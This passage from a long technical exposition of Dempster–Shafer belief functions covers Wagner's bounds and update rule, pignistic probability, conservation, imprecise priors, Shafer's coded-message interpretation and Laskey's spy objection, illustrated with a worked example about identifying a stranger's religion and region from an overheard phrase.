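The probabilities in u must already reflect all the listener's evidence, including the population figures. Suppose instead that 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 only measure how well the sound fits each phrase, as judged by a sound engineer who knows nothing about the country, and that each kind of speaker uses all the phrases open to them equally often. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for each kind of speaker is then the prior times the average fit of their phrases, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1.

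| Speaker | Prior | Average fit | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.053 | 0.29 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.41 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

The posterior for "Protestant northerner" is 0.22, more than twice its supposed upper bound of 0.1. The sound is a poor match for the slang, but Protestant northerners are common and in this example always use slang. Accounting for this raises the probability of the slang from 0.1 to about 0.32. If the listener uses the corrected probabilities as u, the bounds hold again. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) illustrates the same problem with two coded-message cases that have the same belief function but different Bayesian posteriors.

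If Γ wrongly lists a speaker as compatible with a phrase, the bounds are wider than necessary but still correct, but if it wrongly leaves a speaker out, they can be too tight. Suppose Γ doesn't list Protestant northerners as compatible with the anti-Protestant epithet, but they sometimes use it as a joke. Once Γ is corrected, the epithet's 0.3 no longer supports "Catholic", so belief in "Catholic" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the plausibility of "Protestant northerner" rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

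This may seem too large a reduction for a rare joke, because Γ records whether a speaker might use a phrase but not how often. The listener can instead keep the original Γ and allow for exceptions. If the probability that the stranger used a phrase Γ does not allow them is at most ε, then q(A) is at least Bel(A) − ε. An exception rate of 1% would lower the bound for "Catholic" only from 0.7 to 0.69.

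The outcome set X must include the true outcome. The listener assumed that the stranger lives in the country, but the stranger could be a foreign visitor who has picked up some local phrases. If a visitor might have used the slang, the bound for "Catholic" stays at 0.7. If a visitor might also have repeated the piety, the bound drops to 0.3, since only the epithet would still imply that the stranger is Catholic.

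Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, explicitly assumes that exactly one of the listed states is true. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, allows for an "open world" in which the list may omit the truth, and permits mass on the empty set. Shafer regards this as a choice the user makes when drawing up the list. The user can include an extra outcome that none of the evidence rules out.

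When the bounds look wrong, the theorem does not determine which of these assumptions the listener should give up. Someone who remains convinced that "Catholic" has a probability of 0.5 can revise u or Γ instead of changing their mind about the speaker, but they cannot keep that probability together with the original u and Γ.

### When the information is less precise

The listener may be unable to give exact probabilities for the phrases, or may know something about how often different people use them. Wagner and Tonn handle both cases by changing which joint probabilities count as compatible. The lower probability of A is still its minimum probability across the compatible joint probabilities.

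If the conditions on Q are linear equations and inequalities, finding this minimum is a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem that the simplex algorithm can solve. Limits on expected values and conditional probabilities can also be written this way. For example, "the probability of A given B is at least 0.6" becomes Q(A and B) − 0.6 Q(B) ≥ 0.

Suppose the listener keeps the original evidence and also judges that the stranger is at least as likely to be a Catholic southerner as a Catholic northerner. "Protestant northerner" can still have a probability of at most 0.1, and "Catholic northerner" can have at most half of what remains. The probability of "northerner" is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the lower probability of "southerner" rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

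Wagner and Tonn also find a shortcut for a common kind of partial information. Let ℓ be a lower probability on Y that at least one probability function respects, and for each y let λ_y(A) be the lower probability of A given y, which must be coherent. The lower probability of A is then

λ(A) = min Σ r(y) λ_y(A)

where the minimum is over all probability functions r on Y that respect ℓ. No compatible joint probability can give A less than this, because the probability of A is the sum over y of the probability of y times the probability of A given y, and the latter is at least λ_y(A). The minimum is also attainable, since we can choose the lowest permitted conditional probability of A separately for each y. In the linguist problem, this reduces the number of unknowns from 16 to four.

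If the probabilities of the phrases are exact, no minimisation is needed, and λ(A) = Σ u(y) λ_y(A). Suppose the listener judges that the speaker is Catholic with probability at least 0.6 if the phrase was the regionalism, and at least 0.3 if it was the slang. The lower probability of "Catholic" is then 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.85. Dempster's construction is the special case in which the listener knows only which speakers are compatible with each phrase, so λ_y(A) is 1 if y implies A and 0 otherwise.

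The listener might instead know Γ but be unsure of the phrase probabilities. If ℓ is coherent, the lower probability of A is the lower probability that the phrase implies A, which is ℓ({y : Γ(y) ⊆ A}). Suppose the listener will commit only to probabilities of at least 0.3 for the piety, 0.2 for the epithet, 0.1 for the regionalism and 0.05 for the slang. The remaining 0.35 could all belong to the regionalism and the slang, so the lower probability of "Catholic" is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

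If ℓ in this last formula is a belief function, so is the result. The formula with exact phrase probabilities also gives a belief function if every λ_y is one. For other kinds of evidence, the minimum over joint probabilities generally has much less structure, and the listener may not be able to describe it with nonnegative masses.

### Bounds without a true probability

In his 2007 paper, Dempster writes that "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory" and regrets that his original terms, "lower" and "upper" probability, invited the interpretation that a true probability lies between them. The stranger either is or is not a northerner, but the theory does not assume that "northerner" has an unknown correct probability between 0 and 0.8.

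Sometimes the bounds contain an actual value, as in the dinner invitation example, where a definite share of the members will attend. The linguist problem could be similar if u came from records of many times listeners heard the same ambiguous sound. If 70% of those occasions involved the piety or the epithet, and only Catholics use them, then at least 70% of the speakers were Catholic. But Wagner's listener arrives at u by thinking about a single encounter, so such a frequency need not exist.

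*Understanding Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat, 1992) defends the view that the intervals express ignorance about the values of probabilities. Shafer disagrees and gives the example of a witness who says that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car. Similar witnesses have been reliable 90% of the time, which supports a belief of 0.9. But those witnesses were talking about other things, so their record does not provide a frequency of fallen trees. Shafer calls the credal set in such cases "a purely mathematical construct" and argues that there may be no probability of a fallen tree for the 0.9 to bound, because the evidence gives no basis for constructing one.

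Wagner's theorem requires a person who is willing to have a posterior, but it doesn't require a true probability. It bounds the probabilities that this person can hold consistently with u and Γ. Wagner's listener starts with a prior over the speakers and wants to revise it, so a posterior below 0.7 for "Catholic" would contradict the listener's own judgements about the phrases. Someone who accepts the same u and Γ can consistently decline to give "Catholic" any probability. For that person, 0.7 is only the probability that the phrase implies that the speaker is Catholic.

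## Choosing one posterior inside the bounds

The bounds leave the listener a wide choice, since the probability of "northerner" can be anything from 0 to 0.8. Wagner gets from there to a single posterior by adding a judgement about the prior. The argument has two premises:

- *Domination*: the posterior respects the bounds, so q(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every proposition A.
- *Conservation*: given that the stranger used a phrase whose compatible set is exactly E, the probability of A is p(A|E), for every A and every focal set E.

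Conservation means that the phrase rules out everyone outside E but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the people inside it. For example, if the stranger used the piety or the epithet, the listener still considers a Catholic southerner one and a half times as probable as a Catholic northerner, because that is their ratio in the population.

### Wagner's rule

Write E* for the event that the stranger used a phrase whose compatible set is exactly E. Every compatible joint probability Q gives E* the probability m(E), because Q must agree with u about the phrases. Conservation adds that Q(A|E*) = p(A|E). Each phrase has only one compatible set, so exactly one of the events E* occurs, and the probability of A is the sum of its probabilities given each of them, weighted by their own probabilities:

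q(A) = Σ m(E) p(A|E)

This is Wagner's rule. It always satisfies domination, because p(A|E) = 1 for every focal set E inside A, and those sets alone contribute Bel(A). The prior must give each focal set positive probability, or p(A|E) would be undefined.

Many joint probabilities meet both premises, but they all give the same q. Conservation divides the Catholic mass of 0.7 into 0.28 for northerners and 0.42 for southerners, but doesn't settle who used which phrase. Northerners and southerners could split the mass of each phrase in the ratio 2 to 3. All of the northerners' 0.28 could instead belong to the piety, leaving southerners with 0.12 of the piety and the whole 0.3 of the epithet.

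Here is the full calculation for the linguist problem:

| Speaker | From "Catholic" (0.7) | From "southerner" (0.2) | From X (0.1) | Posterior q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Protestant northerner | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Protestant southerner | 0 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

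The probability of "northerner" falls from 0.6 to 0.34, and the probability of "Catholic" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The value of 0.9 is well above the lower bound of 0.7 because Catholics may also have used the regionalism or the slang.

Catholic southerners are now twice as probable as Catholic northerners, although the prior ratio was 3 to 2. Conservation still holds, because it concerns the ratio given that the phrase was a Catholic one. The regionalism could also have come from a Catholic southerner, and this possibility raises the overall ratio.

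If the focal sets do not overlap, Wagner's rule becomes Jeffrey's. Suppose the phrase could only have been a Catholic piety, with probability 0.7, or a Protestant hymn, with probability 0.3. Domination requires at least 0.7 for "Catholic" and at least 0.3 for "Protestant". These minimums sum to 1, so the posterior must assign exactly those probabilities. The speaker is Catholic exactly when the phrase was the piety, so conservation is the same as rigidity. The posterior is 0.28, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.06, in the order of the table. With a single focal set of mass 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

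Wagner's rule can also change a prior that already satisfies the bounds. If the evidence puts mass 0.4 on "Catholic" and 0.6 on X, the lower bound for "Catholic" is 0.4, which the prior of 0.5 satisfies. The rule raises the probability to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. There is a 0.4 probability that the phrase shows the speaker to be Catholic, and if it does not, the probability of "Catholic" is still 0.5, based on the population figures. A method that picked the posterior closest to the prior would leave the probability at 0.5.

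Wagner's rule conditions the prior on each focal set separately and averages the results. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, contrasts such averages with conditioning on several pieces of evidence in turn. In Jacobs's example, 5% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. One patient takes three tests, and two are positive and one is negative. Averaging the three conditional probabilities gives a probability of disease of about 7.3%, while conditioning on the results in turn gives about 4.3%. Conditioning in turn is the natural choice here because all three results occurred. An average is appropriate for the linguist's phrases because they are alternatives, and the stranger uttered only one.

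### The pignistic probability

With a uniform prior, Wagner's rule splits each mass equally among the members of its focal set. The result is what Smets (1999), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, calls the *pignistic probability*, from the Latin word for a wager:

BetP(x) = Σ m(E) / |E|, over the focal sets E that contain x

Here |E| is the number of outcomes in E. In the linguist problem this gives 0.375 for Catholic northerners, 0.475 for Catholic southerners, 0.025 for Protestant northerners and 0.125 for Protestant southerners. Adding the two values for northerners gives "northerner" a probability of 0.40.

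Smets treats these numbers as a basis for action, not as the listener's opinion. On his account, people hold beliefs in the form of a belief function and turn them into probabilities only when they have to act, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. The payment scheme from the previous section, which paid 10, 4, 0 and 2 for the four kinds of speaker, has an expected value of 5.90 under the pignistic probability and 5.52 under Wagner's posterior. Both lie well inside the bounds of 3.2 and 8.8.

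Because it splits mass equally, the pignistic probability depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, as does the principle of indifference. If the listener divides Catholic northerners into practising and lapsed, the Catholic mass splits three ways instead of two, and "northerner" rises from 0.40 to about 0.53. Wagner's rule with the population figures still gives 0.34, because the two new groups share the old group's prior of 0.2. The pignistic probability needs no prior, which is an advantage when there are no population figures.

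### Where conservation fails

Suppose that northern Catholics use the epithet three times as often as southern Catholics, perhaps because they have more Protestant neighbours, and that both use the piety equally often. The odds that a Catholic who uses the epithet is northern rather than southern are 0.2 × 3 to 0.3, or 2 to 1. So the epithet's 0.3 divides into 0.2 for northerners and 0.1 for southerners, while the piety's 0.4 still divides into 0.16 and 0.24.

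| Speaker | With conservation | With the epithet commoner in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The probability of "Northerner" rises from 0.34 to 0.42. Both posteriors lie in the credal set, so the listener cannot tell from the bounds that conservation has failed, and has to know something about how people talk.

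A report that the truth lies in E leaves the prior ratios inside E unchanged exactly when every outcome in E had the same chance of producing that report. Grünwald and Halpern discuss this condition, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*. For the linguist, it means that northern and southern Catholics are equally likely to use one of the two Catholic phrases, that southerners of both faiths are equally likely to use the regionalism, and that all four groups are equally likely to use the slang. The listener must also learn nothing about the speaker from the sound except through the phrase. If the listener noticed a southern accent, the ratios would shift even if these groups were equally likely to use the phrase.

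These equalities can be impossible to satisfy together. If people in the country only ever said the four phrases, Protestant northerners would always use slang. If all groups then used slang equally often, nobody would ever use the other three phrases. Conservation can hold for all three focal sets only because people also say other things.

In the three-prisoners puzzle, the jailer cannot answer in a way that preserves the prior ratios after both possible reports. If b will live, he has to name c, and if c will live, he has to name b. Preserving the ratios would then require him always to say "c" when a will live, and also always to say "b", which is impossible. If he instead tosses a fair coin when a will live, a's chance of living stays at 1/3 after either report, whereas keeping the prior ratios would raise it to 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random holds rather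 infrequently.

This is a reason not to apply Wagner's rule automatically, and Wagner does not recommend doing so. He says the listener has to judge in each case whether conservation holds. A listener who rejects it for the Catholic phrases can treat the piety and the epithet separately, as in the table above, but then has to estimate how their use differs between the regions.

### Two pieces of evidence in succession

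Suppose the listener hears two ambiguous phrases on separate occasions. One puts mass 0.7 on "Catholic" and 0.3 on X, and the other puts 0.6 on "southerner" and 0.4 on X. The listener applies Wagner's rule twice, using the first posterior as the prior for the second step. The result depends on the order:

| Speaker | "Catholic" evidence first | "Southerner" evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic northerner | 0.136 | 0.110 |
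| Catholic southerner | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| Protestant northerner | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Protestant southerner | 0.045 | 0.057 |

Jeffrey's rule has the same property. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that two Jeffrey revisions give the same result in either order exactly when neither revision, if made first, changes the probabilities of the other's cells. Wagner cites their theorem in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*.

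Wagner thinks the dependence on order has caused "much unjustified concern". The probabilities that go into Jeffrey's rule reflect everything the person knows at the time, so the same number can represent different evidence at different stages. In an example of Jeffrey's, four outcomes, 1 to 4, have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first piece of evidence raises the probability of {1, 2} from 0.3 to 0.5, which lowers that of {1, 4} from 0.5 to 19/42. The second raises {1, 4} back to 0.5. In the opposite order, setting {1, 4} to 0.5 would not represent the same evidence, because {1, 4} starts at 0.5 and nothing would change.

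Wagner instead equates what a person learns from evidence with the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of new odds to old odds. The first piece of evidence multiplied the odds of {1, 2} by 7/3, and the second multiplied the odds of {1, 4} by 23/19. If the person applies these factors in the opposite order, the probability of {1, 4} first moves from 0.5 to 23/42, and the final probabilities are the same as before.

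The remedy does not apply directly to the linguist example, because a Bayes factor for the phrases requires the odds of each phrase before the stranger spoke, and Wagner's rule does not require those odds. A listener with the odds could calculate the factors and combine the evidence in any order. A listener without them has to take the first phrase into account when assigning masses for the second, and cannot simply reuse those masses if the order changes.

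### Weaker bounds and imprecise priors

Wagner's formula also works with some lower probabilities that no compatibility mapping can produce. Take the person who will say only that none of the outcomes a, b and c is more probable than the other two together. Möbius inversion gave each pair a mass of 1/2 and the whole set a mass of −1/2. If the prior is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives

q(a) = 1/2 × 0.6/0.9 + 1/2 × 0.6/0.7 − 1/2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

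and about 0.39 for b and 0.15 for c. The prior for a was too high, and the new probabilities respect all the bounds.

Wagner and Carl Sundberg proved that the formula's result stays within the bounds for every positive prior exactly when the lower probability is two-monotone. An earlier example shows how it can fail otherwise. Someone is undecided between two distributions, one giving a, b, c and d 1/4 each and the other giving a and c 1/2 each. Both give {a, b} a probability of 1/2, so the lower bound for {a, b} is 1/2. With prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.85 for a, b, c and d, the formula gives {a, b} only about 0.39.

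The two-monotone case lacks a justification. A mass of −1/2 is not the probability of any event, so there is no event for conservation to be conditional on. Wagner therefore calls the formula a purely formal generalisation in this case, which makes q a candidate for the posterior but does not single it out.

The prior may be imprecise too. Wagner proposes applying the rule to every prior in a set and taking the lowest result for each proposition. Suppose a rival census swaps the two Catholic figures, so that 0.3 of the population are Catholic northerners and 0.2 are Catholic southerners, and the listener accepts any mixture of the two censuses. The posterior for "northerner" is 0.34 under the original census and 0.49 under the rival one, and the mixtures cover everything in between. The phrase evidence by itself gives a much wider range, from 0 to 0.8.

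Checking only the extreme priors is not always enough to find the lowest posterior probability. Suppose the evidence gives two exclusive propositions, E and F, a probability of 1/2 each. One prior gives E 0.9 and F 0.1, and makes A certain given E and impossible given F. Another gives E 0.1 and F 0.9, and makes A impossible given E and certain given F. Each gives A a posterior of 0.5. But an even mixture of the two priors makes A 90% probable given either proposition, so its posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A, which is lower than the 0.5 that each extreme prior gives not-A.

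Caprio and Gong, in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, avoid this difficulty by defining the revised set as all mixtures of the revised extreme priors. They consider only partitions, not overlapping focal sets. Their example is a football match between Juventus and Inter Milan. The prior probability is between 0.27 and 0.52 for a Juventus win, the same for a draw, and between 0.21 and 0.31 for a loss. The evidence is a record of 257 earlier matches that shows Juventus lost 79 but doesn't separate wins from draws. For each extreme prior, Caprio and Gong take a weighted average of the prior and the observed frequency of losses, then keep that prior's ratio of wins to draws. The range for a loss shrinks to between 0.267 and 0.308. The range for a win is still wide, from 0.251 to 0.482, because the record has no bearing on the ratio of wins to draws.

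Ichihashi and Tanaka proposed three other extensions of Jeffrey's rule, for priors that are themselves belief functions. Wagner shows that each averages some form of conditional belief over the focal sets of the new evidence, and that all three agree with his own rule when the prior is an ordinary probability. Oddly, under one of them, belief in a proposition conditional on itself can be less than 1. Wagner's main objection is that none of the three comes with a condition like conservation that specifies when to use it. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) describes further versions of Jeffrey's rule for belief functions, including one that doesn't preserve the conditional beliefs it starts from. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) holds that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model.

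### Leaving the posterior indeterminate

A person can also decline to choose one posterior. Huisman argues in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (2014, online edition 2022) that for some kinds of information the rational response is a family of posteriors. The main case is the Judy Benjamin puzzle. Judy is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Headquarters tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. Many people think the probability that she is in Blue territory should stay at 1/2, but minimising relative information raises it to about 0.53. Huisman holds that the message does not determine one answer, and that the same is true wherever people have minimised relative information to pick a posterior.

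The linguist's evidence has a similar gap, because u and Γ do not show how northern and southern Catholics differ in their speech. Wagner can reply that conservation fills this gap with a further judgement, and that someone who makes it has no reason to keep the other posteriors. The disagreement is then about whether the listener has grounds for that judgement. The listener may know of no difference in how the two groups speak without having reason to think there is none, and only such a reason clearly supports conservation.

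Partial knowledge can narrow the bounds without fixing a single posterior. Suppose the listener is confident only that neither group of Catholics uses the two Catholic phrases more than twice as often as the other, and accepts conservation for the other focal sets. The northerners' share of the Catholic mass is then between 1/4 and 4/7, and the probability of "northerner" is between 0.235 and 0.46, a range that includes Wagner's 0.34.

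A broader defence of sets of posteriors, which Vallinder describes in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is that evidence is often too thin to justify a precise probability, so a person should keep every probability function compatible with it. Models of this general kind are used in statistics, economics and engineering as well as philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. A defender of single probabilities can answer that being unsure which posterior the evidence supports is different from holding all of them.

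Sets can also make learning difficult, a problem known as *belief inertia*. Suppose a person starts with every probability for "northerner" strictly between 0 and 1, and then gets evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. Each probability rises, but the set still fills the whole range, and more evidence of the same kind will not narrow it. *A dilemma for the imprecise bayesian* (Kim, 2016) considers two principles for updating when the evidence is also imprecise, and finds a difficulty with each. The linguist avoids inertia because the population figures rule out extreme priors, so even a listener who doubts conservation can end up with a range as narrow as 0.235 to 0.46.

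## Shafer's reading: belief as strength of evidence

Wagner's listener has a prior and wants a posterior, so the listener treats the belief of 0.7 in "Catholic" as a lower bound on the posterior. Shafer instead took the same number to measure how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, whether or not anyone forms a posterior.

As a doctoral student, Shafer found the rules of probability convincing for objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He preferred an older picture of belief, which he found in the work of the nineteenth-century logician William Donkin, in which a person has a fixed amount of belief to distribute over the possibilities. Shafer added that some of this belief can go to a group of possibilities without being divided among them. In the linguist problem, 0.7 of the listener's belief goes to the two kinds of Catholic together. For Shafer, the 0.7 need not divide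 between north and south at all, whereas someone who reads the numbers as bounds on a probability will ask how it really divides. He chose the name "belief function" to prevent that reading, and in 1992 he was disappointed to find that many people still read the numbers that way.

### Frames, simple support and weight of evidence

Shafer calls the outcome set X the *frame of discernment*, because it must be detailed enough to discern what the evidence shows. If a clue suggests that a burglary was an inside job, the frame has to distinguish insiders from outsiders. If another clue suggests that the burglar was tall, but an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the two clues interact, and the frame must also cover whether there was a stool.

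The linguist's listener would lose information by using a frame with only "Catholic" and "Protestant". The regionalism, like the slang, would then provide no evidence, and the masses would be 0.7 on "Catholic" and 0.3 on the whole frame. If the listener later learned that the stranger could not be a Protestant southerner, the regionalism would be evidence that the stranger was Catholic. Someone who had kept only these two masses could not draw that conclusion.

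The simplest evidence supports one proposition and nothing else. A *simple support function* represents such evidence by putting mass s on a set A and the remaining 1 − s on X. The testimony of the witness who may have been drunk is an example, with s = 0.8 and A = {Peter, John}.

Now suppose two independent witnesses both say that the stranger is Catholic, and their testimony deserves support of 0.7 and 0.5. The English bishop George Hooper worked out the total in 1699. The testimony fails to establish the proposition only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the combined support is 0.85. In general, the uncommitted parts multiply:

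1 − s = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Dempster's rule for independent evidence gives the same result. Shafer defines the *weight of evidence* for A as

w = −log(1 − s)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the weights of independent evidence for the same proposition add: w = w₁ + w₂. With logarithms to base 2, support of 1/2 has weight 1, support of 3/4 has weight 2 and support of 7/8 has weight 3. Each further unit halves the uncommitted belief, and certainty would require infinite weight. Apart from the choice of base, no other continuous measure of support adds this way.

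The weights add only if the witnesses can fail independently. If the second witness only reports what the first one said, both must be reliable for the report to establish anything. Hooper's rule for such a chain multiplies the reliabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, less support than either witness would provide alone.

Some belief functions, including the linguist's, do not come from simple support functions. Combining independent support for "Catholic" and for "southerner" would put some mass on Catholic southerners, because both pieces of evidence could be sound at once. The linguist's belief function puts no mass there, because the stranger uttered only one phrase and none of the four phrases singles out Catholic southerners.

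### Evidence as a coded message

Reviewers of the 1976 book asked what a degree of belief of 0.7 means and how a person could arrive at one. Bayesians could answer in terms of bets. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, answered that people have no precise degrees of belief until they construct them by comparing their evidence with a scale of *canonical examples*, which are idealised cases where the numbers are known.

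The Bayesian's standard examples are games of chance, in which chance determines the truth. A Bayesian who gives "Catholic" a probability of 0.7 judges that the evidence supports it about as well as would knowing that a random process produces a Catholic 70% of the time. The Bayesian does not have to think that a random process actually chose the stranger.

For belief functions, chance determines what a message means. A sender picks a code at random from a list, uses it to encode a true message and sends the result. The recipient knows the codes and the chance of each, but not which one the sender picked. Decoding the message with any of the codes yields a statement of the form "the truth is in A", where the set A depends on the code. The chances of the codes serve as u and the sets A as the compatible sets, so masses and beliefs follow as before. The recipient needs no assumption about how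 the truth came about. In the linguist problem, the overheard sound corresponds to the coded message, and the four phrases are four ways to decode it.

Shafer illustrates simple support with an example that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician J. H. Lambert, adapted here to the stranger. All members of a certain choir are Catholic. A device that gives a true report with chance s, and a false one otherwise, reports that the stranger sings in the choir. If the report is true, the stranger is Catholic. If it is false, the stranger is not in the choir but may still be Catholic. So s is the chance that the argument is sound, and the chance that the stranger is Catholic could be higher.

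A theory of lower probabilities would need its own canonical examples, in which chance generates the truth and a person knows only that the chances belong to a certain set. Every belief function is also the lower probability of some such set, so the two theories can produce identical numbers, but the methods differ. A person using lower probabilities divides the problem into questions, such as whether A is more probable than B, and answers each from all the evidence together, whereas a person using belief functions divides the evidence into items, judges each one separately and then combines the judgments.

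Shafer applied this reading to a house in Kansas. He wanted to remove a wall between the kitchen and the next room, and wondered which of the two rooms had been the original building. His evidence came from the ceiling, the crawl space, the neighbours and his experience of how people in Kansas did things. No statistical model covers such a question, but one can ask how far to trust each clue. Philosophers still debate whether to model degrees of belief with belief functions or with sets of probabilities. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, proposes belief functions as the model for degrees of belief that respect the evidence.

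Betting does not settle the choice, because a person can set prices by either theory without risking a sure loss. Shafer knew of no betting scheme in which avoiding sure loss leads to exactly the belief functions. When critics ask why degrees of belief should be infinitely monotone, he can answer only from within the theory, that coded messages produce such functions and Dempster's rule combines them. He accepts that another theory might be better. To show this, one would have to compare complete analyses of real problems and see which are more insightful.

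### Laskey's spy

Laskey objected in 1987 that this is not enough. A person may agree that their evidence resembles a coded message and still want to know why the theory's treatment of coded messages is the right one. Her test case is a spy sent to discover whether the enemy will attack at dawn. The spy may learn that there will be an attack, learn that there will not, or learn nothing. She then reports in one of two codes, picked at random:

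| What the spy learned | Code 1 (chance 1/3) | Code 2 (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | APPLE | APPLE |
| No attack | CHERRY | BANANA |
| Nothing | BANANA | CHERRY |

The message, BANANA, means "no attack" under code 2 and "the spy learned nothing" under code 1. The mass is therefore 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame, so Bel(no attack) = 2/3 and Bel(attack) = 0. Pichon still uses this example to teach what a mass function means.

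A Bayesian would also ask how likely the spy was to learn each thing. Let the prior odds that she learned "no attack" rather than nothing be a to 1. BANANA arises from learning "no attack" only with code 2, and from learning nothing only with code 1. If the choice of code doesn't depend on what she learned, the posterior odds are a × 2/3 to 1/3, or 2a to 1. These odds match the masses only if a = 1.

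In Laskey's second example, code 1 uses BANANA both for "no attack" and for nothing, and everything else stays the same. BANANA still means "no attack" under code 2 and still leaves both possibilities open under code 1, so the belief function is unchanged. But "no attack" now leads to BANANA under either code, so the posterior odds are a × (1/3 + 2/3) to 1/3, or 3a to 1.

| Prior odds, "no attack" to nothing | Mass on "no attack" in both examples | Posterior that she learned "no attack", first example | Posterior, second example |
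|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The first row is a problem for reading belief as a lower bound. The probability of no attack is the probability that the spy learned there will be none, plus some share of the probability that she learned nothing. If an attack is almost certain whenever she learns nothing, that share is close to zero. In the first example, the posterior for "no attack" can then be as low as 1/3, although the supposed lower bound is 2/3.

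This happens because the message changes the probabilities of the codes. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the spy usually learns nothing, in which case only code 1 produces BANANA. Seeing BANANA therefore makes code 1 more probable and lowers the probability of code 2 from 2/3 to 1/3. If the recipient uses the new probabilities as u, Bel(no attack) is 1/3 and the bound holds again.

Wagner's theorem still holds, since it requires u to reflect all the evidence, including the message. The bound failed in the same way with the sound engineer's scores in the linguist problem. Anyone who wants a bound on a posterior therefore needs to check whether the numbers in u come from before the message, as they do in Shafer's canonical example, or after it.

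### Whether the chances still hold after the message

Shafer defended this step in a 1981 footnote. Before the message arrives, the chances are the natural degrees of belief about which code the sender picked, and he suggests that they remain so afterwards. A statistician could instead treat the true message as an unknown quantity and model how each possible message would lead to the observed one, but Shafer doubts that such a model is much use without other evidence about the true message. He later called his step "continuing to believe" the chances. Similarly, in Fisher's fiducial argument, a person who has read a measuring instrument goes on using the known distribution of its errors, without a prior for the quantity measured.

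According to Shafer's later work, one continues to believe that nobody could get rich by betting at those odds with a simple strategy. On that account, the first row of the table is not much of a problem for him. Someone who knew that spies learn nothing four times as often as they learn "no attack" could make money against odds of 2 to 1 on code 2 by betting on code 1 whenever BANANA arrived. A recipient who knows this has evidence about the message and should stop believing the original chances. The dispute is about recipients who don't know it.

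Pearl argued that people should care about the probability that a proposition is true given the evidence, not the probability that the evidence implies it. Shafer replies that the first probability sometimes does not exist. Pearl may be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but it is unclear how that rate applies to his own house on a particular sunny afternoon. In Laskey's summary of this position, someone who has no sensible probability model for part of a problem need not accept what such a model would imply.

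A Bayesian can reply that some of those implications hold whatever the model's numbers are. A Bayesian can tell that 3a is greater than 2a without knowing a. In the second example there is one more way for "no attack" to have produced the message, so every prior that gives some probability to both "no attack" and nothing makes "no attack" more probable there than in the first. The belief function is the same in both examples, so it doesn't reflect a difference on which all these priors agree. This objection is stronger than the broken bound because it doesn't depend on information that the recipient lacks.

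A defender of Shafer could answer that code 2 implies "no attack" in both examples and code 1 implies nothing about the enemy in either, so the evidence proves the same things with the same chances. The defender could also refuse to count the second example as canonical, since decoding BANANA with its first code does not give a single message. Laskey anticipates this. Shafer's justification was that the evidence bears on the attack only through which code the sender used, and she sees no reason for this to hold in the first example but not the second.

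The same belief of 2/3 in both cases is acceptable as a measure of how much the evidence proves. But it does not reflect how likely an attack is, because the second message is more reassuring than the first.

### The transferable belief model

The coded messages brought probability back into Shafer's theory, and he acknowledges that they took him closer to Dempster's starting point. Philippe Smets's 1990 paper *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (Smets, 2013) instead presents a version of the theory that posits no underlying probability. It starts from the masses and treats them as parts of a person's belief. When the person learns that some outcomes are impossible, each mass moves to whatever remains of its set, which gives the *transferable belief model* its name.

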